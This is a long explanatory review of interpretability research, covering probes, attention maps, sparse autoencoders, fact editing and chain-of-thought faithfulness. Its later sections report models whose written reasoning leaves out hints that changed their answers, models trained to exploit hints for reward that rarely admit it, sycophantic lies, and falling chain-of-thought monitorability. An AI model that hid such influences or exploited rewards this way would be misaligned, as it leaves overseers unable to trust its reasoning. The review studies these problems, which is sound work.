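|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% / 4.7% | 79.5% / 94.0% | 86.8% / 93.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 14.6% / 4.9% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 71.0% / 94.0% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 73.0% / 90.2% | 86.9% / 94.1% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

The newer methods give stronger evidence than the original experiment that BERT uses all three properties. But they also show that that experiment greatly exaggerated the effect of removing them. Without grammatical relations, BERT loses about 7 to 15 points of accuracy, rather than the 87 originally reported.

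A removal that doesn't hurt the model's performance is also hard to interpret, because these methods remove only what a linear probe can read, and later layers may rebuild the property from what is left. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the input words unmasked, probes on the later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points of accuracy.

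### Right answers behind wrong ones

More recent studies probe for truth instead of grammar. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to predict whether a model's answer was wrong. The probes worked best at the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The researchers scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

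On trivia questions, the probe for Mistral 7B Instruct scored 0.85 at the answer tokens and 0.71 at the last token. The best detector that used only the model's output probabilities scored 0.75. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the probe scored 0.83 at the answer tokens and the best output-probability detector scored 0.79, so most of what the probe could detect could also be detected from the output probabilities.

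Orgad and colleagues also report that a model may encode the right answer but consistently generate a wrong one. Titles like theirs suggest that the model knows the answer and withholds it. In *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?*, Duan, Yang and Tam (2024) similarly ask how far models are "aware" of hallucinating, and compare the hidden states for genuine and made-up responses. Differences between these states don't require awareness and might arise, for instance, because models make up answers mostly about obscure subjects.

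Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, give "know" an exact meaning. They take a set of correct and incorrect answers to a question and score each answer using the model. Knowledge is then the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

K = (pairs with the correct answer ranked higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

Two correct phrasings and three wrong answers make six pairs, and a scoring method that ranks five of them correctly gets K = 0.83. K therefore depends on the scoring method. An external method uses only the model's token probabilities, such as the probability of writing the answer, or of writing "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. An internal method can use hidden states, and Gekhman's team used a linear probe for this. They say a model has hidden knowledge if an internal method gives a clearly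 higher K than every external one.

They tested three models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, sampling 1,000 answers to each question. The probe beat all the external methods, by an average of 40% in relative terms (a rise from 0.5 to 0.7, for example). The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 9B but only 14% for Llama 3 8B. For 56% of the questions, every sampled answer was wrong, so the researchers added the correct one. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts.

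This is good evidence that sampling misses something a probe can find in the hidden states. But the comparison favours the probe, which was trained on labelled answers to some 2,000 other questions of the same four kinds, while the external methods had no such training. A classifier trained on token probabilities might close part of the gap. The probe also scores answers that someone has already supplied, so "hidden knowledge" here is closer to recognition, as when people recognise a name they can't recall.

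Under Gekhman's definition, a claim such as "the model knows who wrote this book" can also mean that a trained probe ranks the right name first. That ranking depends on the probe's training as well as on the model, and it doesn't show that the model uses the information. If the model fully used what the probe reads, it would presumably give the right answer.

### Whether a truth probe detects truth

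Researchers also dispute whether these probes detect truth at all. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) recounts that Burns and colleagues used the logical relation between a statement and its negation to find, without labels, a direction in hidden states that tracks truth. Marks and Tegmark then reported that such a direction carries over from one factual subject to another. Orgad and colleagues disagreed that truth has one universal encoding. Their probes transferred between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts, but on other tasks did no better than detectors based on output probabilities.

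*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) gives an example of how a probe can fail. From layer 4 onwards, a probe trained on simple factual statements separates true from false almost perfectly. But when the statements contain "not", the same kind of probe has an AUC close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, which means that it calls true statements false and false ones true. Because its errors are so consistent, the probe must be detecting something. It may be detecting whether the things in a statement belong together, as Paris and France do, which is a good sign that a simple statement is true but that a statement with "not" is false. The problem disappears in the middle layers.

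*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) offers a compromise in which general truth directions exist alongside narrower ones. Linear probes transferred well between most of the domains it tested, including empirical, logical and ethical truths, but failed on some kinds of lying, such as sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. Probes trained on all the domains together did well, which the paper takes as confirmation of its view. That seems right for the domains tested, but it doesn't guarantee that the probe would catch a new kind of lie, as a lie detector would need to.

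### From readable to used

A well-controlled probe is enough to show that a property is decodable. Showing that the property can affect the output requires changing it in the hidden states and seeing the output change, as Li's team did with Othello discs. This still doesn't show that the model normally uses the property, because an edited hidden state may be unlike any that real text produces. Suppose a number in the hidden state stays between 1.0 and 1.1 on ordinary prompts, and the output changes when a researcher sets it to 10. The number can affect the output, but it may explain none of the differences between the model's ordinary answers. Better evidence comes from edits within the natural range, or from copying in a hidden state from another real prompt (patching). Ordinary differences in the property should also predict differences in the output.

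Published practice follows this order only in part. Control tasks have become familiar. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents them as a baseline for probes, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies them to part-of-speech probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) combines probes with patching by using probes to predict which hidden states will lead to a correct answer when patched in. States from earlier positions in the written reasoning succeed more often than those from later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The study therefore also trains control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes beat these controls.

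Better methods for removal experiments have spread more slowly. Among papers since 2024 that mention neither mean projection nor LEACE, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found 59 that cite *Amnesic Probing* and 125 that cite its removal method. Many of these may cite the older work only in passing, so the counts don't show how many researchers still rely on it.

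## "The highlighted word or named feature explains the answer"

Some tools present a model's internal numbers in a form people can read at a glance. Attention maps shade each word of a text by how much weight the model gives it, and newer tools list named features, such as "words expressing kindness", that are active while the model works. Specialists have often assumed that the darkest word or the most active feature caused the answer. That conclusion needs further evidence, and some of the scores that seemed to provide it are nearly as high for networks that have learned nothing.

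### A map of three words

Suppose a small network classifies the phrase "a dull film" as positive or negative. It computes a hidden state for each word. Attention gives each word a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Scores of 0, 2 and 0.7 become weights of 0.10 for "a", 0.71 for "dull" and 0.19 for "film". The network averages the hidden states using these weights, then uses the average to classify the phrase. An attention map shades "dull" darkest, so "dull" appears to have made the result negative.

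Suppose each hidden state is a single number, with negative numbers standing for negative sentiment. "A" has 0 and "dull" has −3. The hidden state at "film" includes information about the word before it, so it has −3 too. The average is 0.10 × 0 + 0.71 × (−3) + 0.19 × (−3) = −2.7. Swapping the weights of "dull" and "film" leaves the average at −2.7, but the map now highlights "film". Deleting "dull" would change the verdict, because the hidden state at "film" would then be neutral. The original map highlighted the right word, but you couldn't tell that from the weights alone.

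### "Attention is not Explanation"

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found the same thing in real networks. Most were recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, with a single attention step at the end, whereas a transformer has attention in every layer. They were trained to classify texts or answer questions, so they were not language models. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

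To compare with other measures, they deleted each word in turn and recorded how much the output changed. They also computed gradients, which estimate how much the output would respond to a small change in a word. They then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. For gradients, the average τ ranged from −0.02 to 0.49 across the datasets. It was much higher, from 0.50 to 0.79, in simpler networks that process each word separately. This fits the "dull film" example, where the problem is that a hidden state includes information about a neighbouring word.

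Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's weights 100 times, and often the prediction hardly changed. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste", from the phrase "what a waste of time". The alternative weights highlighted "was", and the network's output was 0.01 in both cases. Changing the weights did change the output in some cases, such as when a network predicted from a hospital discharge summary that a patient had diabetes. This is probably because a few words in such a summary are decisive.

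### "Attention is not not Explanation"

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied within months in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They accepted the comparison with other measures but not the experiments with alternative attention weights. A network computes these weights from the text, using components trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had bypassed those components and shuffled or optimised the weights separately for each text. An average review in one dataset has 179 tokens, so it's no surprise that many sets of 179 weights produce the same single number. Nobody had shown that a trained network would produce such weights itself.

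They first checked whether the networks needed attention by giving every word the same weight. On two news datasets, this lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, by less than 0.01, so they set those datasets aside. On the diabetes data, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also retrained each network from different random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied so much between these ordinary networks that the very different weights from the earlier search seemed less surprising.

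Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained rival networks to match the original predictions while using weights as different as possible. This worked, though the weights usually couldn't move as far as in the earlier experiments without changing the predictions. As a last test they passed various sets of weights to a simpler network that sees each word without its neighbours. The table shows its F1 scores:

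| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Single sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Rival network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were the best guide on three datasets and nearly the best on the fourth, so they are not arbitrary. But the test shows only whether the weights point to words that are informative on their own, not which words the original network relied on. In the "dull film" example, a network that processes each word separately would treat "film" as neutral, so the original weights would help it and the swapped ones wouldn't.

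The two papers also used "explanation" in different senses. Jain and Wallace wanted to know which words were responsible for the output, and held that an attention map can't show this if a very different map would fit equally well. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguished a faithful explanation, which describes what the model did, from a plausible one, which gives a person a convincing reason and doesn't have to be the only one. They disagreed with Jain and Wallace less than the titles suggest, and largely agreed about faithfulness. They confirmed with their rival networks that alternative weights exist, and warned against looking to attention for "one true, faithful interpretation".

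Later researchers mostly asked when attention is informative and how to improve on it. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports that Serrano and Smith removed words in order of importance to see how soon the decision flipped. They found that attention weights combined with gradients predicted the flip better than weights alone. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists modifications that the critique inspired, such as forcing attention onto fewer words. It also cites Bastings and Filippova, who asked why anyone needs attention as an explanation when other methods are designed to measure a word's importance.

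The view that attention weights explain a model's output persisted alongside criticism of it. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) calls the weights a direct indication of what a model finds most important, but soon afterwards tells researchers to be extremely careful about drawing conclusions from them. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why language models sometimes write a word that the prompt forbids, makes a weaker claim, describing attention as a routing signal that doesn't directly indicate what information the model uses. In the cases where most failures occurred, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average of 1.1% of the attention when the model failed and 1.2% when it succeeded, and "Do not" received 0.6% either way.

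### From neurons to features

Researchers who wanted to label what a network represents looked at single neurons, the numbers that its layers compute. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the space of hidden states.

For example, a hidden state with two numbers can represent three concepts, with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If the state is (−0.5, 0.87), the second concept is active. The first number is non-zero for all three concepts, so anyone who studies it alone will find that it responds to each of them. The scheme works only if few concepts are active at once, because the three directions together cancel out to (0, 0).

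A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions. It is a separate network, trained on a model's hidden states, that rebuilds each hidden state x from a large set of directions d:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each z is the activity of one feature, and most are zero. Training minimises the error in the rebuilt state plus a penalty on activity,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

where x̂ is the rebuilt state and λ sets how strongly training favours using few features. (Some versions limit the number of active features instead.) For a hidden state of 2,304 numbers in Google's Gemma 2 2B, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with 73,728 features, typically with 80 to 320 active at a time.

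The features come without names, and there are so many that researchers usually have a language model label them. The model reads the passages on which a feature is most active and writes a description, such as "math expressions". To score the label, another copy of the model uses it to predict which of 100 further passages activate the feature. A good score means the label describes when the feature is active. The score doesn't measure how the feature affects the answer, and the feature may not even come from something the model learned.

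### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model labelled 100 features from each autoencoder. The researchers scored the labels with a slightly different test, in which a model had to judge whether the words marked in a passage were the ones that activated the feature.

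For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. A random network can't have learned what a deadline is, but it still turns the same word into nearly the same numbers each time. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that is active only on "deadline", and the label "the word deadline" will be accurate. In a control where every occurrence of a word got a new random embedding, the scores fell almost to chance.

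In a trained model, features in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. In the random models, features in later layers still mostly responded to only one or a few tokens. The standard scores did not capture this difference. They separated trained from random networks better in small models, and earlier work on one-layer transformers had found a clear difference. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average label score is not evidence that autoencoders have found what a model has learned, not that autoencoders fail to find it.

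### Random features in a trained model

Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the autoencoder rather than the model. They began with artificial data whose true directions they knew. Each data point was a sum of about 20 of 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space, and some directions occurred far more often than others. Four kinds of autoencoder rebuilt the data about equally well, explaining 71% of the variance. Three found only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all among the most frequent, and the fourth found 43%.

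Nobody knows the true features of Gemma 2 2B, so the team compared fully trained autoencoders with restricted ones. In one version, the directions stayed fixed at random values. In another, the part that determines when each feature is active stayed random. In a milder version, the directions could move during training but had to stay close to their random starting points. Its labels scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for full training.

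The handicapped autoencoders also did well in an experiment that changed the features at "Paris" so that the model would place the city in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The fully trained autoencoders scored 0.72 to 0.74, depending on how many features could be active, and the mildly handicapped version reached 0.78. So even a successful, targeted edit is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the concepts the model uses.

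The paper's summary overstates the results by saying that its baselines "match" full training, because that claim rests largely on the mild version. The mild version requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 between a direction and its starting point, where 1 means identical. A direction that meets this limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to its starting point. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the mild version can still learn a lot. The truly random versions did noticeably worse on most tests. With fixed random directions, the autoencoder explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% with full training, and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on the editing test. When the part that decides when features are active was random, only about 30% of features had label scores above 0.7.

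### What features are good for

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test of how well probes detect harmful intent in users' prompts. An ordinary linear probe on the hidden states did better than probes restricted to sparse autoencoder features, especially on kinds of prompt that were missing from the training data. The team then gave work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. This was a fairer test of the features than a label score because it compared them with a simpler existing method on a practical task.

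A probe needs labelled examples, so researchers can use it to look only for concepts that somebody has already thought of. Features need no labels in advance, so a researcher can browse them for something unexpected, then test it by other means. Anthropic's researchers worked this way in their experiments on how Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes, though their features came from a related tool called a transcoder, which Korznikov and colleagues didn't test. There is also evidence that features can reflect training. Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess-playing models in which autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones.

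By 2026, even critics were arguing about how to evaluate features rather than whether to abandon them. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders. They suggest a new autoencoder should clearly beat the random versions before anyone credits it with finding real features. That is a sensible minimum, but an autoencoder could pass it and still have features with misleading labels.

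### Where a fact is and where to change it

A similar mistake is to conclude that finding where a model recalls a fact shows where to edit it. Work published by Kevin Meng and colleagues in 2022 made this conclusion seem natural. To find the part of a model that recalls a fact, such as the city where a landmark stands, they added noise to the embeddings of the landmark's name, which spoiled the answer. They then restored the original hidden states one place at a time to see which brought the answer back. Restoring the middle layers at the last token of the name had a strong effect. When the team rewrote weights in a middle layer, the model gave a new answer of their choosing.

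*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found that the layer where tracing locates a fact does not predict the layer where editing works best. The tracing and editing results can both be right because the experiments measure different things. Restoring a hidden state shows that it carries enough information to bring the answer back. Editing changes the weights, and since each layer adds its output to the same stream, a change in one layer can override what another contributes. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the fact was stored in the edited layer. Tracing may still correctly describe how the model recalls the fact, but anyone who wants to change the fact has to compare edits at different layers.

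### The dead salmon

In 2009 a group of neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. Standard software found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to track the emotions. A scan covers thousands of spots, and if each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 50 in every 1,000 will produce one. The group had deliberately left out the usual statistical correction for this to show what happens without it.

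*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem in a worse form. It illustrates this by running 300 film-review sentences through a BERT model with random weights. Many of the model's internal numbers correlate with whether a review is positive, and a probe predicts this better than chance. The paper notes that the correlations are an easy case, because the standard correction would remove them. The probe, however, is detecting real information, because even a random network gives different words different hidden states. It would still be a mistake to say that the network had learned about sentiment or used that information.

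The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on a version of the model that lacks whatever the researcher claims to have found, and to report how much stronger the effect is in the real one. The researcher can randomise all the weights, randomise a single block of layers to test whether the result depends on that block, or use a partly trained model to help show when the result appears during training. Many of these comparisons need no retraining. Twenty random versions are enough for a basic significance test, because if the effect is stronger in the real model than in all of them, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. In the paper's own test of probes, some findings disappear and the remaining effects shrink considerably.

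Random baselines don't solve what *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* considers the deeper problem, which is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same measurements. Jain and Wallace's alternative attention maps are a simple example. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. Interventions can also be hard to interpret, because a model can contain several mechanisms that are each enough to produce an answer. If a researcher disables one and the answer stays the same, another may have taken over, so the first may still have mattered. *Dead Salmons* recommends more targeted interventions, and reporting every explanation that fits if researchers can't narrow them down to one.

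This position paper presents its formal framework as tentative. It exempts exploratory work, such as browsing features for ideas, for which its standards would be too strict. The standards apply once a researcher claims that a particular word, feature or layer produced the answer.

### Which checks caught on

Researchers have adopted these checks unevenly. They were comparing probes on trained and random networks as early as 2018, and in 2024 Shi and colleagues introduced formal hypothesis tests for circuits, the groups of components thought to produce a behaviour. Random baselines for sparse autoencoders were still unusual enough in 2026 that Korznikov and colleagues presented theirs as a new protocol. Interventions are common in work on features, but the editing results suggest that interventions need random baselines too. Google DeepMind's comparison with a simple probe had the most visible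 effect, because it led the team to move its effort elsewhere.

Claims have also become narrower, including the critics'. Other papers cite the study by Heap and colleagues under an earlier title, "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers", which could suggest that the method finds meaning in noise. In the current title, Heap and colleagues fault the metrics instead, and they acknowledge in the paper that an autoencoder might be accurately describing simple things a random network does, such as distinguishing between words.

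## "The written reasoning shows how the answer was reached"

Many language models now write out intermediate steps, called chain of thought, before they answer. Attention maps and lists of features need special tools, but anyone can read this text, and it looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2025) reports that practitioners often take it as one. Many researchers do too. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought also treated it as a way to interpret the model. The share was higher in some fields where mistakes are dangerous, at 16 of 42 medical papers and 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems.

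The written reasoning often contributes to the answer, but experiments since 2023 have shown that it can leave out something that changed the answer. These experiments don't justify some people's conclusion that the reasoning is useless.

### What the written steps do

In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. To answer "30" straight away, it must do the whole calculation before it writes its first token, and a network with a fixed number of layers can perform only a limited number of operations in sequence. If the model first writes "c² = 25 + 144 = 169", those tokens become part of its input, so the next calculation can start from 169 instead of from the two legs. It then writes 13 and adds the three sides, which are now all in the text.

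The text passes on intermediate results, but it doesn't describe the calculation behind each one. A model could recall "√169 = 13" from memory or work it out, and a reader would see the same text. The model also doesn't have to use what it has written. In another example from Barez and colleagues, a model wrongly gives the hypotenuse as 16, then a few lines later adds 13 to the other sides without mentioning a correction. A reader who followed the written steps would get 33, but the model answers 30.

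Extra tokens can help even when they mean nothing. Barez and colleagues cite experiments by Pfau and others in which models that could produce filler, such as rows of dots, solved problems they had failed without it. Each additional token gives the network more computation, whatever the token is. So a better answer after written reasoning doesn't prove that the stated reasons produced it.

The usual training also does not reward an accurate account of how the model reached its answer. Developers use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to train "reasoning models", which write long chains of thought. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) explains that this training typically does not check the text before the answer.

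Researchers can change a model's written reasoning to test how much it affects the answer. Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning of Claude models short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the effect varied substantially from task to task.

### Hints that go unmentioned

To show that written reasoning omits an influence, a researcher has to know of one, and the easiest way is to plant it. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked multiple-choice examples in which the correct option was always in the same position, followed by a new question. The models often chose the option in that position. As Barez and colleagues recount, the written explanations never mentioned the pattern and argued for whatever answer the model had picked, including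 wrong ones. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. (Barez and colleagues also give 36% as the share of answers that changed, which is a different quantity.)

Those models had no special training in reasoning. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two that did, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They used six kinds of hint, and Young later adapted the same six for his own study, which shows how the procedure works:

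1. The model answers a multiple-choice question, and picks B, say.
2. It gets the same question with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as "A Stanford professor who is an expert in [subject] believes the answer is [target]". Other hints claim that the model chose the target before, put it in a tag labelled as the answer key, or say that somebody obtained it through unauthorised access.
3. If the model now picks the target, the researcher counts the hint as having influenced the answer.
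4. For those cases only, a judge, usually another language model, decides whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The result is

faithfulness rate = (influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all influenced answers).

If 30 answers out of 100 switch to the hinted option and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 12 of them, the rate is 40%. Chen and colleagues reported rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. They also found that the reasoning tended to be longer when it left the hint out, so length does not show that the reasoning is complete. Rewarding correct answers in training raised the rates only modestly before they levelled off. When models were instead trained to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

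### One model, five rates

These percentages depend heavily on the test, though people often quote them as if they were properties of the models. DeepSeek-R1 has had at least five very different scores. Besides the 39%, Barez and colleagues cite a study by Chua and Evans that found 59%. Young's figure is 74.8%. He also cites a test on logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

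Young ran 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 questions. He attributes part of the gap between his result and that of Chen and colleagues to his more explicit hints, and part to the judge. He scored the same answers in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, software first looked for telltale words such as "professor" and passed the text to a panel of three models only if it found none. He also ran a simple keyword search on the reasoning and the final answer separately:

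| Model | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Keywords, then panel | Keyword in reasoning | Keyword in final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% | 89.6% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

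Qwen3.5-27B has the highest rate of the 12 models by one method and the seventh highest by the other. For the professor hint, the overall rate was 97.3% when measured by keywords and 53.9% when judged by Claude Sonnet 4. One likely reason is that a model can mention the professor in its reasoning without giving the professor's opinion as the basis for its answer. Young compared the automatic judges only with each other, not with human labels, so the comparison doesn't show which method is more accurate.

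Size explained little of the variation between models, and the type of hint mattered more. Claude Sonnet 4 found an acknowledgement in 79.4% of cases with the "unauthorised access" hint but in only 35.5% when the hint was an answer the model had supposedly given earlier.

Young interprets the gap between reasoning and final answers as a sign that models recognise the hint internally and suppress it in what they tell the user. The keyword counts can't show that, because a final answer is usually short and leaves out most of the reasoning, relevant or not. But the gap matters to anyone who sees only the final answer, because some models include almost nothing about the hint there.

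### What the rate leaves out

The formula counts only answers that switched to the hinted option. In Young's study, 10,276 of the 29,880 runs with a hint in the text switched, so the formula leaves out about two thirds of them. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67–76% of cases, and that many failed to mention the cue in these cases too. A hint can affect the reasoning even when the model doesn't choose the hinted option, for example by making the model check one option more carefully.

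The rate also wrongly counts some answers that the hint didn't influence, because a model that is unsure among four options may switch to the hinted one by chance.

*Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* quotes an Anthropic report that Claude Opus 4 uses such clues much less often than earlier models, in some settings hardly at all, which makes the test less informative. The post argues that the method still mostly works. But if a model switches its answer only a few times, its rate is based on those few cases, which may not be typical.

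### Incomplete or unfaithful

Barez and colleagues see these omissions as part of a larger problem. They call written reasoning faithful only if its steps are correct and causally affect the answer, and the text includes the relevant causes. A transformer performs many calculations in parallel and may reach the same answer by several routes at once. A single sequence of text can follow at most one of those routes, so they expect some mismatch between the text and the computation to persist as models grow. They support the continued use of written reasoning for debugging and expert checking, but they advise against treating it as sufficient evidence of how a model works. They also recommend testing whether changing a step changes the answer.

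Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that the hint test confuses an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. Any short account of a large parallel calculation has to leave things out. On three small models, the hint test classed at least 80% of explanations as unfaithful. They then tested some of these explanations another way, by training the model to unlearn one written step at a time. In most settings with the two Llama models, at least half of the explanations tested had a step that changed the answer when the model unlearned it. The model therefore relied on something in those explanations, even though they omitted the hint.

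Their other argument is weaker. They sampled many explanations for each question and computed the probability that at least one in k mentions the hint. For the professor hint, this rose to nearly 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B at k = 16, and they conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness comes from allowing too little text. But a figure of this kind rises for any model that mentions the hint now and then. If each explanation had an independent 13% chance of doing so, the probability for 16 would be

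1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

and a user who reads one explanation would still miss the hint 87% of the time. For the other two models the figure stayed below 0.5, and for two other types of hint extra samples hardly helped at all. A later version of the paper by Zaman and Srivastava adds reasoning models and keeps the same argument.

Kambhampati and colleagues go further than Barez and colleagues and object to calling the text "reasoning" or "thinking", because those words encourage users to trust an answer that comes with plausible-looking steps. Their claim is only about what the text means to a reader, and they leave open that researchers may find out how it helps the model. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) likewise concludes that such text improves performance without being interpretable to the user. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which models trained on random or corrupted intermediate steps did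 about as well as models trained on correct ones.

DeepSeek's developers were impressed when their model wrote "aha" in the middle of a problem, as if it had had a sudden insight. Kambhampati and colleagues answer that the model has no internal state that could have changed, because each step differs from the one before only by one more token in the input. They are right about the input, but the model computed hidden states before it wrote "aha", and one of them might have encoded that an earlier step was wrong, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for "rabbit" active before it wrote the line. The word alone can't settle whether this happened, so it would take an experiment on the hidden states to find out.

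### When the task needs the steps

The hints in these studies are easy to use. After reading that a professor favours D, a model can pick D without any working, so it doesn't have to write about the hint. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tried hints that were harder to use in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). One was a note about a software change, which gave the expected answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a phrase of Latin filler text. The phrase has 54 characters, so the answer is 4,056.

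METR also replaced the multiple-choice questions with hard mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers, which rules out lucky guesses. It kept only problems that the model got wrong in all ten attempts, so a right answer had to come from the clue. METR then asked each model to work out the clue without written reasoning. If the model gave the right answer at most 1% of the time, METR classed the clue as requiring written reasoning.

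Using a relaxed definition of faithfulness, METR found only three of 21,272 runs with such clues in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. Suppose the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that in a dream it had to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 to get 23. This passes the relaxed test because the whole calculation is shown, but it fails the strict test that Chen and colleagues used because the model made up the dream. By the strict definition, models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues.

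The design partly explains this outcome, since a model that can't solve a clue without writing has to write something. But the model could have written reasoning nobody could follow, and it almost never did. METR also asked another model, o3, to detect from the reasoning alone whether the answer came from a clue. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue, and about the same share when the clue was so easy that the reasoning often didn't mention it. It also correctly identified 96.2% of the runs that didn't use a clue.

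The false alarms would matter more in ordinary use than in the experiment. If one answer in 1,000 came from a hidden clue, then in every 100,000 answers the detector would correctly flag about 99 and wrongly flag about 3,800. METR also used a rather unnatural prompt that made the models use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time.

METR and its opponents are mostly answering different questions. One is whether anything besides the stated reasons affected an answer, such as a loan recommendation. A reader can't tell this from the written reasoning, because a bias may not require any intermediate steps. The other is whether a model carried out a long calculation or a plan with many parts, which a reader has a good chance of seeing in the text. That chance depends on the model, and in September 2026 OpenAI reported lower monitorability for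 GPT-6 Astra, meaning that its written reasoning gives an observer less information.

### Fifteen disks

People can also read too much into steps that a model fails to write. The best-known case involves Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models on puzzles that could be made harder by adding pieces and found that accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* took this as further evidence that such models can't reliably reason beyond what they were trained on. Willison, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, considered the result less significant. He saw the puzzles as a more thorough version of the trick questions that already expose failings in language models, made hard enough that the models run out of output tokens.

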